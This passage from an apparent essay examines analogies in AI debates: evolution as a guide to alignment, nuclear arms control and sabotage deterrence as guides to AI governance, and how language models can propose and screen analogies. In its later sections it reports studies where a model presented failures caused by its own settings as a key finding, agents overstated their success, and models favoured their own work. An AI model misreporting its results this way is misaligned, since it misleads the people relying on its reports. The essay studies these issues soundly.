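For the last two claims, anyone who lacks independent grounds for the theory still has to rely on the comparison with evolution. As with Liao's steamboat, replacing the comparison with a general principle doesn't remove that reliance if the comparison is the only reason to believe the principle. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and listed the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the intended goals) among the questions left open.

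### Using the dispute to test models

This dispute could supply good test items, because the same source appears with conclusions of different strength and the participants have stated which relations they think matter. Some possible items:

| Source | Conclusion | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | A selection process can produce something with different goals | Holds |
| Human evolution | AI training will almost certainly do so | Experts disagree |
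| A hand-reared chimpanzee | A friendly AI will become dangerous | Not shown |
| A golden retriever | A friendly AI will stay friendly | Not shown |

The two animal items are a matched pair. If the text gives no facts about how training shapes motives, a model that accepts one and rejects the other is probably responding to the animals' reputations. The two evolution items use the same source but change the conclusion from "can" to "almost certainly", to test whether a model detects the difference.

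An answer key for the disputed item would mostly reflect the views of whoever wrote it. A panel of people who agree with Pope would mark down a model that agreed with Mowshowitz, and averaging the two camps' scores would give a middling score that neither considers right. Both men have spent years on the subject and still found each other's standard of evidence baffling, so more discussion might not produce the agreement that the LMCA raters reached on many critiques.

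Researchers could instead ask a model to name the relation each side relies on and a finding that would change each side's mind. Those answers are easier to mark, because the participants can say whether a model has described their position correctly. But the essays are public, so a model could repeat Pope's objection from memory. Researchers could check for this by altering the facts, for example by describing a developer that trains millions of small networks, deletes each one and keeps only a slightly improved design. Pope's objection should then be much weaker, and a model that repeated it anyway would not be following the argument.

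Developers may also change how closely AI resembles evolution. One commenter has asked whether training models to reason at length before answering already brings AI closer to evolution's two levels, with fast thinking inside a slower training process. If future systems also keep learning while people use them, and pass on what they learn, a judgment about the analogy that was right for the models of 2023 could be wrong for later ones.

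## What has the nuclear comparison contributed to AI governance?

People who compare AI with evolution are usually predicting how an AI system would behave. People who compare it with nuclear weapons are usually recommending what governments should do about it. "AI is like nuclear weapons" covers at least four analogies, and each needs AI to share a different relation with its source:

| Nuclear source | Conclusion about AI | Relation that AI must share |
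|---|---|---|
| The destruction of Hiroshima | AI deserves the priority that governments give to nuclear war | It can cause destruction on that scale |
| Control of uranium | Restricting chips will keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands | Nobody can get the dangerous product without the input |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An international agency can enforce limits | Inspectors can measure what separates permitted from forbidden activity |
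| Mutual assured destruction | Threats between rivals can prevent a race | Each side can see the forbidden act and make it not worth committing |

The analogy with Hiroshima is circular because it assumes that AI could be as destructive as the bomb, which is what it is supposed to show. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that researchers often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. Every government saw in 1945 how much harm the bomb could do, but no event has shown that AI could do as much. Anyone who thinks it could has to argue for that from facts about AI.

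### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, then added items from reference lists. Works had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations, and 43 remained. An essay arguing only that the comparison is useless would probably not have qualified. The sample therefore shows how people use the analogy, but not how often it leads them to the right policy.

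Many of the lessons are warnings. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord concludes that even with that level of security, an AI developer's rivals would be close behind, so developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject AI plans that do the same. They add that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

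Other authors in the review compare AI to nuclear power stations instead of bombs. They recommend that AI developers be required to show that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators are. This approach doesn't depend on hostile states cooperating, but it requires somebody to measure the risk. Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

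Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz's example of a useful failure is the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Critics point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that it changes quickly, and that private companies develop most of it.

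Those objections rest on facts about software that a critic could have learned without studying the IAEA. But the comparison does raise a question the critic might otherwise have missed, which is what exactly an AI inspector would count. That qualifies as a contribution by Bartha's lenient standard, which only requires an analogy to show that an idea deserves investigation.

The nuclear comparison has influenced ambitious proposals, but that isn't evidence that they would work. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of atomic energy, which shows that such a proposal can reach leaders, but they didn't adopt it. Hatz also argues that researchers should keep examining the analogy because policymakers already use it. That is a good reason to study it, but influence doesn't show that an analogy holds, since the Korean precedent in Khong's history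 of the Vietnam War was influential too.

### Uranium, chips and copied models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares the chips that train AI models with uranium. Advanced chips and enriched uranium both take a lot of capital to produce, and both have peaceful and harmful uses. Regulators can also measure the quality of both, using a chip's operations per watt and uranium's level of enrichment.

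They acknowledge two limits, according to Hatz. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to the release of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Suppose that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of enriched uranium:

```
100 kg of enriched uranium   →  4 bombs, then none
1 stolen file of weights     →  any number of copies
```

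A thief still needs chips to run the copies, but far fewer than it took to train the model. The relation therefore holds for training, since restricting chips can limit who trains a large new model as long as training requires many of them. It fails for a model that somebody has already stolen or published, because restricting chips can't take it back. Better training methods can also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb.

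### Inspecting warheads and inspecting models

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give this example and find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence about its future behaviour that experts everywhere would accept.

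Inspectors might be able to measure how much computing a training run used. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

```
computation = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million (100 days)  ≈  3.5 × 10^25 operations
```

Measuring the total computation used to train a model could verify a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on a particular ability. The total would be the same whether the model had learned to design medicines or to plan air raids.

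Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more hopeful about verification. In Hatz's summary, Baker argues that if states concentrate on hardware and prepare the technical methods early, the remaining difficulties could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled. Baker also noted that states gave AI security a low priority and so would accept only less costly verification than they had for nuclear weapons.

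In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a treaty on military AI faces a further problem, because the same program might organise a company's deliveries and a swarm of drones. Inspectors would have to look closely enough to expose military and commercial secrets, which no state wants. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. These markers are meant to give inspectors a difference to detect, like the one they found between the two Soviet missiles.

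Fujimoto and Benz accept most of these difficulties but still defend nuclear precedents for military AI. They give three reasons: the risks are comparable, nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could verify, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The first reason is an assumption, and the third makes the analogy easier to explain but not more accurate. The long record is the best reason, but choosing a precedent for its successes can mislead.

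Their own discussion of biological weapons shows that, on verification, AI resembles those weapons more than nuclear ones. The convention banning biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, despite decades of negotiation. They blame the variety of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. AI shares all three features, and they expect it to be even harder to verify.

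They use the nuclear record mainly to argue that AI researchers should help develop new verification methods. The fact that physical measurements made some nuclear treaties possible is enough to support that conclusion. They also suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, because they hypothesize that computing power tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally, and they call for research to test this.

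### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither nuclear power attacks because the other would have enough weapons left to destroy it in return. Each side can avoid that retaliation by not attacking, so the threat of worse retaliation gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear doesn't work this way in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. A simplified version of the model shows why:

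```
q = chance that deployment ends in disaster    D = cost of the disaster to each side
V = value of being first                       S = value of being second

deploy first:            (1 − q) × V  −  q × D
let the rival go first:  (1 − q) × S  −  q × D
difference:              (1 − q) × (V − S)
```

The harm from the disaster, D, cancels out because each side suffers it no matter who causes it. A worse disaster therefore gives neither side an extra reason to wait. This assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and at the same risk. Tan contrasts the result with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the period before a race begins, in which rivals can keep cooperating if the harm from the disaster would outweigh the benefit of being first.

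A threat to punish whichever state races could restore the reason for restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes such a threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals sabotage the project. They could covertly spoil its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The proposal is both a prediction that states will behave this way and advice to make the arrangement more stable.

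In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and doubt that MAIM meets any of them. The last column of this table covers whether sabotage would need each condition.

| What made MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Does sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear act triggers the response | Missing: AI improves gradually | Yes, at least roughly |
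| The other side sees the act in time | Missing: states could hide projects | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing | No: sabotage can work anonymously |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain | No: the saboteur acts first |
| The response succeeds | Uncertain: states can rebuild or move projects | Yes |
| The weapons stay under control | Uncertain | No: a risk of losing control is another motive for sabotage |
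| Both sides understand the arrangement | Missing | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption but critics judge it by the standards of retaliation. This answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike, which count against the analogy but not the policy. They also partly answer the problem of an unclear trigger by proposing a red line, AI research that runs with no human involvement, and by pointing out that vague threats can deter too. The United States, for example, has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response.

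The same example also counts against the policy. Wildeford and Delaney point out that if America might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would be risking nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

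Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised an objection that applies to both the analogy and the policy. A state that holds back from building superintelligence loses the project, and a state that rivals sabotage also loses the project. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and repairs after sabotage cost 5:

```
hold back:                                     0
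race, with a 90% chance of being stopped:      0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5  =  5.5
```

Racing is still worthwhile in this example, even though it will probably fail. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, would not only fail but also lose its cities. Sabotage deters racing here only if the racing state's resulting loss exceeds about 11, and heavier damage makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a series of escalating attacks would slow even a determined state and push it towards safer methods. They also argue that an AI race would be dangerous even without MAIM.

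Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say their argument depends on AI's own features. If so, their case should hold without the analogy, and much of it does. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, its supply chains are fragile, and a state would have good reason to fear a rival with superintelligence. But once they set the analogy aside, they can't cite the decades without nuclear war as evidence that MAIM would keep the peace.

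### Which part of the Cold War?

Strategists also draw opposite advice from the Cold War. The superpowers limited missile defences by treaty, which kept both sides vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same idea to AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which worked because neither side could succeed with a first strike. Mazarr recommends protecting and dispersing AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and recommend resilience.

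Some writers who apply the nuclear comparison to AI disagree about what a data centre corresponds to. Cold War stability required cities to be vulnerable and missiles to be protected. By that logic, states should leave data centres exposed if they correspond to cities and protect them if they correspond to missiles. A data centre that runs hospitals and also designs weapons corresponds to both, so we can't tell from history which advice to follow. That depends on whether a state that feared losing its data centres would become more cautious or more likely to strike first.

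Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that nuclear vulnerability may be unique. A few warheads do enormous damage and are very hard to stop, so neither superpower had to choose to be vulnerable. He adds that AI may still make societies vulnerable enough to create a similar situation. But the US AI industry is large, spread across many companies and partly duplicated, so the United States would have to deliberately make it vulnerable to attack if it wanted to reassure rivals that way.

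James Fearon, in the same collection, questions whether superintelligence would let a state dominate a nuclear power. The nuclear power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off any network, and nobody could rehearse destroying them all at once. This objection concerns the weapons that states actually have, so it doesn't involve an analogy. If Fearon is right, rivals have less reason to risk a war over an AI project.

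Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

```
China expects American superintelligence to disempower it       70%
if so, China delays American AI by at least six months          60%
if so, the United States backs down                             60%

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%
```

These are one person's estimates, but they show where to look for evidence. None of the three steps mentions MAD. Delaney separately considers whether states should want this outcome, because that also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much a delay would improve safety.

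### Starting from another technology

Nuclear weapons are only one possible source of analogies for AI. Hatz lists others from Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors, including the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Someone who starts from climate change might propose an international scientific panel instead of inspectors.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, shows how much the recommendations change:

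| AI compared with | Main concern | Recommended policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Irreversible global harm | Independent audits, incident reports, export controls |
| The Industrial Revolution | Lost jobs and concentrated wealth | Retraining, wage insurance, open standards, widely available computing |

Makrehchi considers the comparisons complementary, and a government could combine audits with retraining. But it also has to decide whether to restrict or widen access to powerful computing. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to compare AI to weapons of mass destruction rather than to electricity, which favours restriction. Widening access is the better policy if most users would do useful work and the rest would do limited harm, while restriction is better if a few users could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop. Comparing AI to steam engines or nuclear warheads can't establish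 which is true of a particular model.

Makrehchi also finds history reassuring, because societies eventually found ways to govern earlier technologies. This argument has the same survivorship bias as the swimmers' stories about helpful dolphins, since a civilisation that a technology had destroyed would leave nobody to write about it.

### Which lessons hold up?

The fact that 43 works draw on nuclear history, or that politicians mention it, doesn't help to sort its lessons. They have fared differently under scrutiny:

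| Lesson | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead | Survives | The motive exists today, though the Baruch Plan is a single case |
| A secret technical lead may not last | Survives | Spies can steal ideas and weights |
| Controlling the input limits who can make the product | Survives in part | It can apply to training, but not to copying |
| An agency can inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material | Fails for now | No measurement shows what a model will do |
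| Rivals will avoid an AI race because MAD prevented nuclear war | Fails | MAD punished an attack after it happened, while MAIM requires one in advance |
| Inspectors can verify limits on computing | Untested | It depends on methods that states would have to agree on |
| The threat of sabotage will slow a race | Untested | It depends on what rivals can see and what they will risk |

Before signing a treaty, two governments could test whether they can verify each other's use of computing. One side would hide a training run that the treaty would forbid among the ordinary work of several data centres, and the other side's inspectors would try to find it. Repeated trials would show how often the inspectors missed the run and how often they raised a false alarm. Nobody can safely test the threat of sabotage this way, because a trial attack on a rival's data centre could start the war the threat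 is meant to prevent.

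## How can strategy work use models to find and check analogies?

Strategy work means deciding what to do where evidence is thin and feedback is slow. Officials deciding whether to rely on threats of sabotage, for example, can't run a trial first. A drone maker setting its prices is also doing strategy work, as is an AI safety researcher choosing which future problems to prepare for. Any of them may learn of a mistake only years later, when it is hard to tell which assumption caused it.

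AI safety researchers have a particular reason to want help from models. Cooper and colleagues, who built the Conceptual Reasoning Index, hope that models will help people understand their situation, plan ahead and find ways to reduce the risks from AI. Experiments can't settle many of the questions involved, such as how to govern AI. Cooper and colleagues argue that once models do this work as well as human experts, AI output might far exceed what people produce unaided. Whether people deal with the risks in time could then depend largely on whether this help arrives before the dangerous abilities do.

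If models write most of the arguments, they will probably also supply most of the bad analogies, and people won't have time to check them all. The reasoning models in the strategy study made coherent mistakes, such as advising that one size does not fit all, which a manager could easily repeat to a board. A leader who defends a false analogy may lose the confidence of subordinates, according to *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, because a persuasive vision helps coordinate an organisation.

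Errors can also spread between organisations that use the same model. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without reasoning training produced a narrow "hivemind" of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. If ten ministries ask the same model for a precedent and all get the same one, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

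### Who proposes and who selects?

*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* proposes two ways to divide the work. Models can generate many candidate analogies for people to select from, or people and models can work independently and then compare results. The experiment tested neither arrangement, because the students and models worked separately and no student saw a model's suggestions.

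Having models propose analogies makes sense because people seldom recall a source from a distant subject, while a model can list 20 in a minute. The case for having people select among them is weaker than the study's abstract suggests, because the best reasoning models, when given a hint, were about as precise as the students. A better reason is that people know things about the target that aren't in the prompt. For example, the drone maker's sales staff may know which customers fly only at harvest time.

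Working independently takes longer, but the researchers suggest it because people who always start from a model's list may lose the skill of finding analogies themselves. A list can also keep people from thinking of other ideas, as the story of the general's divided army did for Gick and Holyoak's students. A team can get some of this protection with little extra effort by having people write down their own candidates before they see the model's.

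The researchers recommend choosing an arrangement by weighing the harm from missing an analogy against the harm from accepting a false one. They suggest relying on models' recall where a miss would do more harm, as in a fast-moving crisis, and on people's selection where a false analogy could do irreversible harm, as in a major investment. They add that false analogies usually harm businesses more than missed ones do. If one person misses a sound analogy, a colleague may still think of it.

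Crisis response is a doubtful example, however. Lyndon Johnson's advisers on Vietnam were short of time, and relying on the Korean precedent probably did far more harm than overlooking one more comparison would have. Time pressure also makes it harder to weed out false leads. A better guide is what the team will do with the analogy. A team choosing what to investigate should accept candidates freely, because a false analogy wastes only an afternoon of reading, but it should accept very few before it commits money or troops.

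### Screening twenty candidates

Suppose a model proposes 20 analogies, of which 4 are sound, and a judge (a person or another model) accepts 90 per cent of the sound ones. The table shows the results if the judge also accepts 25 per cent of the unsound ones, and if a stricter judge accepts only 10 per cent of them.

| | Accepts 25% of unsound | Accepts 10% of unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analogies accepted | 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 |
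| Unsound analogies accepted | 0.25 × 16 = 4.0 | 0.10 × 16 = 1.6 |
| Precision | 3.6 / 7.6 = 47% | 3.6 / 5.2 = 69% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |

The list contained four bad analogies for every good one, so more than half of the analogies a judge accepts are unsound, even if the judge rejects three-quarters of the bad ones.

At 47 per cent precision, acting on an accepted analogy is worthwhile on average only if the gain from a sound one is at least 1.1 times the loss from an unsound one (53/47). At 69 per cent, the gain need only be 0.45 times the loss (31/69).

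Asking the model for more candidates can make matters worse. If its best ideas come first, a request for 40 more might add only one sound analogy:

```
60 candidates: 5 sound, 55 unsound

accepts 25% of unsound:   4.5 / (4.5 + 13.75) = 25%
accepts 10% of unsound:   4.5 / (4.5 + 5.5)   = 45%
```

Precision falls, even though the judge is as good as before, because a larger share of the list is unsound. With the more lenient judge, the longer list yields about one more sound analogy and nearly ten more unsound ones. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* similarly warns that giving a language model many models of the world, like those the investor Charlie Munger advised people to carry in their heads, might only elicit a lot of ill-fitting analogies.

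A second judge can help, but only one who makes different mistakes. Suppose a person screens the 7.6 analogies that the lenient judge accepted:

```
independent mistakes:   0.90 × 3.6 = 3.24 sound    0.25 × 4.0 = 1.0 unsound    precision 76%
shared mistakes:        0.90 × 3.6 = 3.24 sound    0.80 × 4.0 = 3.2 unsound    precision 50%
```

In the second row, the person accepts 80 per cent of the unsound analogies that got past the first judge, perhaps because the model's arguments for them are persuasive. The extra check then has almost no benefit and also rejects some sound analogies.

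### How good is models' judgment in open-ended research?

The acceptance rates in these calculations are invented. Studies from 2026 don't report real rates for analogies, but several of them did test models on research tasks that require judgment.

In a section of its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 that Cooper and colleagues cite, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, "had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". METR found agents exceptionally strong on problems where they could try many approaches and easily check their progress, but a government can't try out many precedents for a war in this way.

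METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none useful. But performance on this task had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A design can presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR.

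Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch applies to employees. The researchers count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment.

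One reported mistake is close to a false analogy. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its figures were right, but the cause was the token budget, and a reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

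Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A team therefore can't choose a model to judge analogies on benchmark scores alone. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of the analogies it proposes.

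Models did much better at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose research on American politics. Without knowing who wrote what, human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but graders preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to his. The graders found the models' research questions less valuable, although this may reflect differences in taste, since the human graders did not consistently agree with one another about the questions.

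If this ability carries over, a strategist could learn more by asking a model how to test an analogy than by asking whether it holds. Models also seem to be good at checking claims when they can run code to do it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies over 12 weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. A model can't check a comparison between Vietnam and Korea this way because there is no code to run.

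A model's own account of its success is a poor substitute for such a check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gains, and the paper's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

The evidence on using a model to judge ideas is mixed. Evans found that automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and that telling a model to act as a scientist hardly helped. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings might learn the same preference.

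### Will people catch a model's bad analogies?

If models propose analogies and people choose among them, the result depends on whether people reject the ones that are persuasive but unsound. The experiments in which people judged well gave them an easier task. Gentner and colleagues' participants rated pairs of stories without anyone arguing that the stories matched, whereas a language model usually gives reasons for its analogy and can answer objections.

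Readers in Nahar and colleagues' study were more lenient toward fallacies they attributed to a person, whether or not that person had AI help, so people may be more careful with a suggestion they know came from a machine. A strategist may question an analogy in a chat window, while colleagues accept the same analogy in a memo under the strategist's name. Labeling the analogies that came from a model might help.

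Asking strategists to justify the analogy in writing could backfire, as it did in Sieck, Quinn and Schooler's study. They should probably record a first verdict before they read the model's argument or write their own. They may also keep candidates that fit what they already believe, as Evans's scientists favoured ideas like their own and Johnson's advisers kept the Korean precedent.

Some people may not check at all. In the strategy study, the researchers excluded two students who had pasted in answers from a language model after being told not to.

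An experiment could directly test whether a model's arguments mislead strategists. The strategists would judge a list of analogies, some of which lack the relation that the conclusion needs, and half of the strategists would also see a model's argument for each analogy. If that half accepted more of the unsound analogies, the arguments would be misleading them.

A team can run a small version by adding a few analogies it knows are unsound to each list it screens. If the selectors accept two of eight of these, the best estimate is that they accept 25 per cent of unsound analogies, as in the first column of the screening table. But with only eight, the true rate could be from about 3 to 65 per cent, so the team would need to combine results from many decisions.

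### A procedure for checking an analogy

The evidence on people, models and philosophical arguments suggests a sequence of six steps. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* mentions firms such as JustPark, which applied Airbnb's business model to unused parking spaces. Suppose another firm wants to try this in a new city.

1. **State the conclusion.** "We are Airbnb for parking" isn't a conclusion. "Residents will offer enough spaces to meet demand near the station" is one, and it could turn out to be false.
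2. **Name the relation it needs.** Residents must have spaces that are empty when drivers want them, and the payment must be worth the trouble.
3. **Look for evidence of that relation in the target.** Someone counts the empty driveways near the station on a weekday morning and asks their owners what they would accept. A model can plan the survey, but it can't supply the results.
4. **Search for rival sources.** People also let their garages for storage, usually to one customer for months. If parking is more like storage, the firm should arrange long leases with commuters instead of hourly bookings.
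5. **Ask for the strongest difference.** A traveller pays for whole nights, while a driver pays for a few hours. The owner of a driveway therefore earns much less from each booking and will put up with much less trouble.
6. **Allow the answer "none holds".** The prompt should state that the model may reject every source, including the one the firm prefers.

It makes sense to run the fifth step in a new conversation, preferably with a different model, without saying who proposed the analogy or who likes it. This reduces the risk that the model will defend its own suggestion or agree with the user.

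Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on related tasks, but the rest is inference.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the conclusion | Inferred | The liquid-drop model of the nucleus held for fission but not for energy levels |
| Name the relation | Tested on stories, with mixed results | Examples that named the proverb helped GPT-4 with far analogies, while matching events made a small model worse on near ones |
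| Look for evidence in the target | Inferred | Agents check claims well when they can run code |
| Search for rival sources | Partly tested | Models found more similar precedents when they proposed five and then chose, but nobody checked whether the precedents were sound |
| Ask for the strongest difference | Partly tested | Models judged stories slightly better after writing hints that contrasted the options |
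| Allow "none holds" | Inferred | Li and colleagues' models could reject all five precedents but did so for only about one event in ten |

Evans gives another reason to state the "none holds" option explicitly. In that study, no model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) unless prompted to, whereas people did so more freely. Stating the option may not be enough, though, since Li and colleagues' models already had it. A team could test whether it is enough by occasionally giving the model a list with no sound analogy.

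The third step takes the most time, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to skip it or let the model guess. If the team can't look for the evidence before it decides, it can write down what the plan assumes and when it will check those assumptions. For example, the parking firm could write that it needs 200 driveways near the station by the end of March, then count its listings in April to see whether the comparison with Airbnb has misled it.
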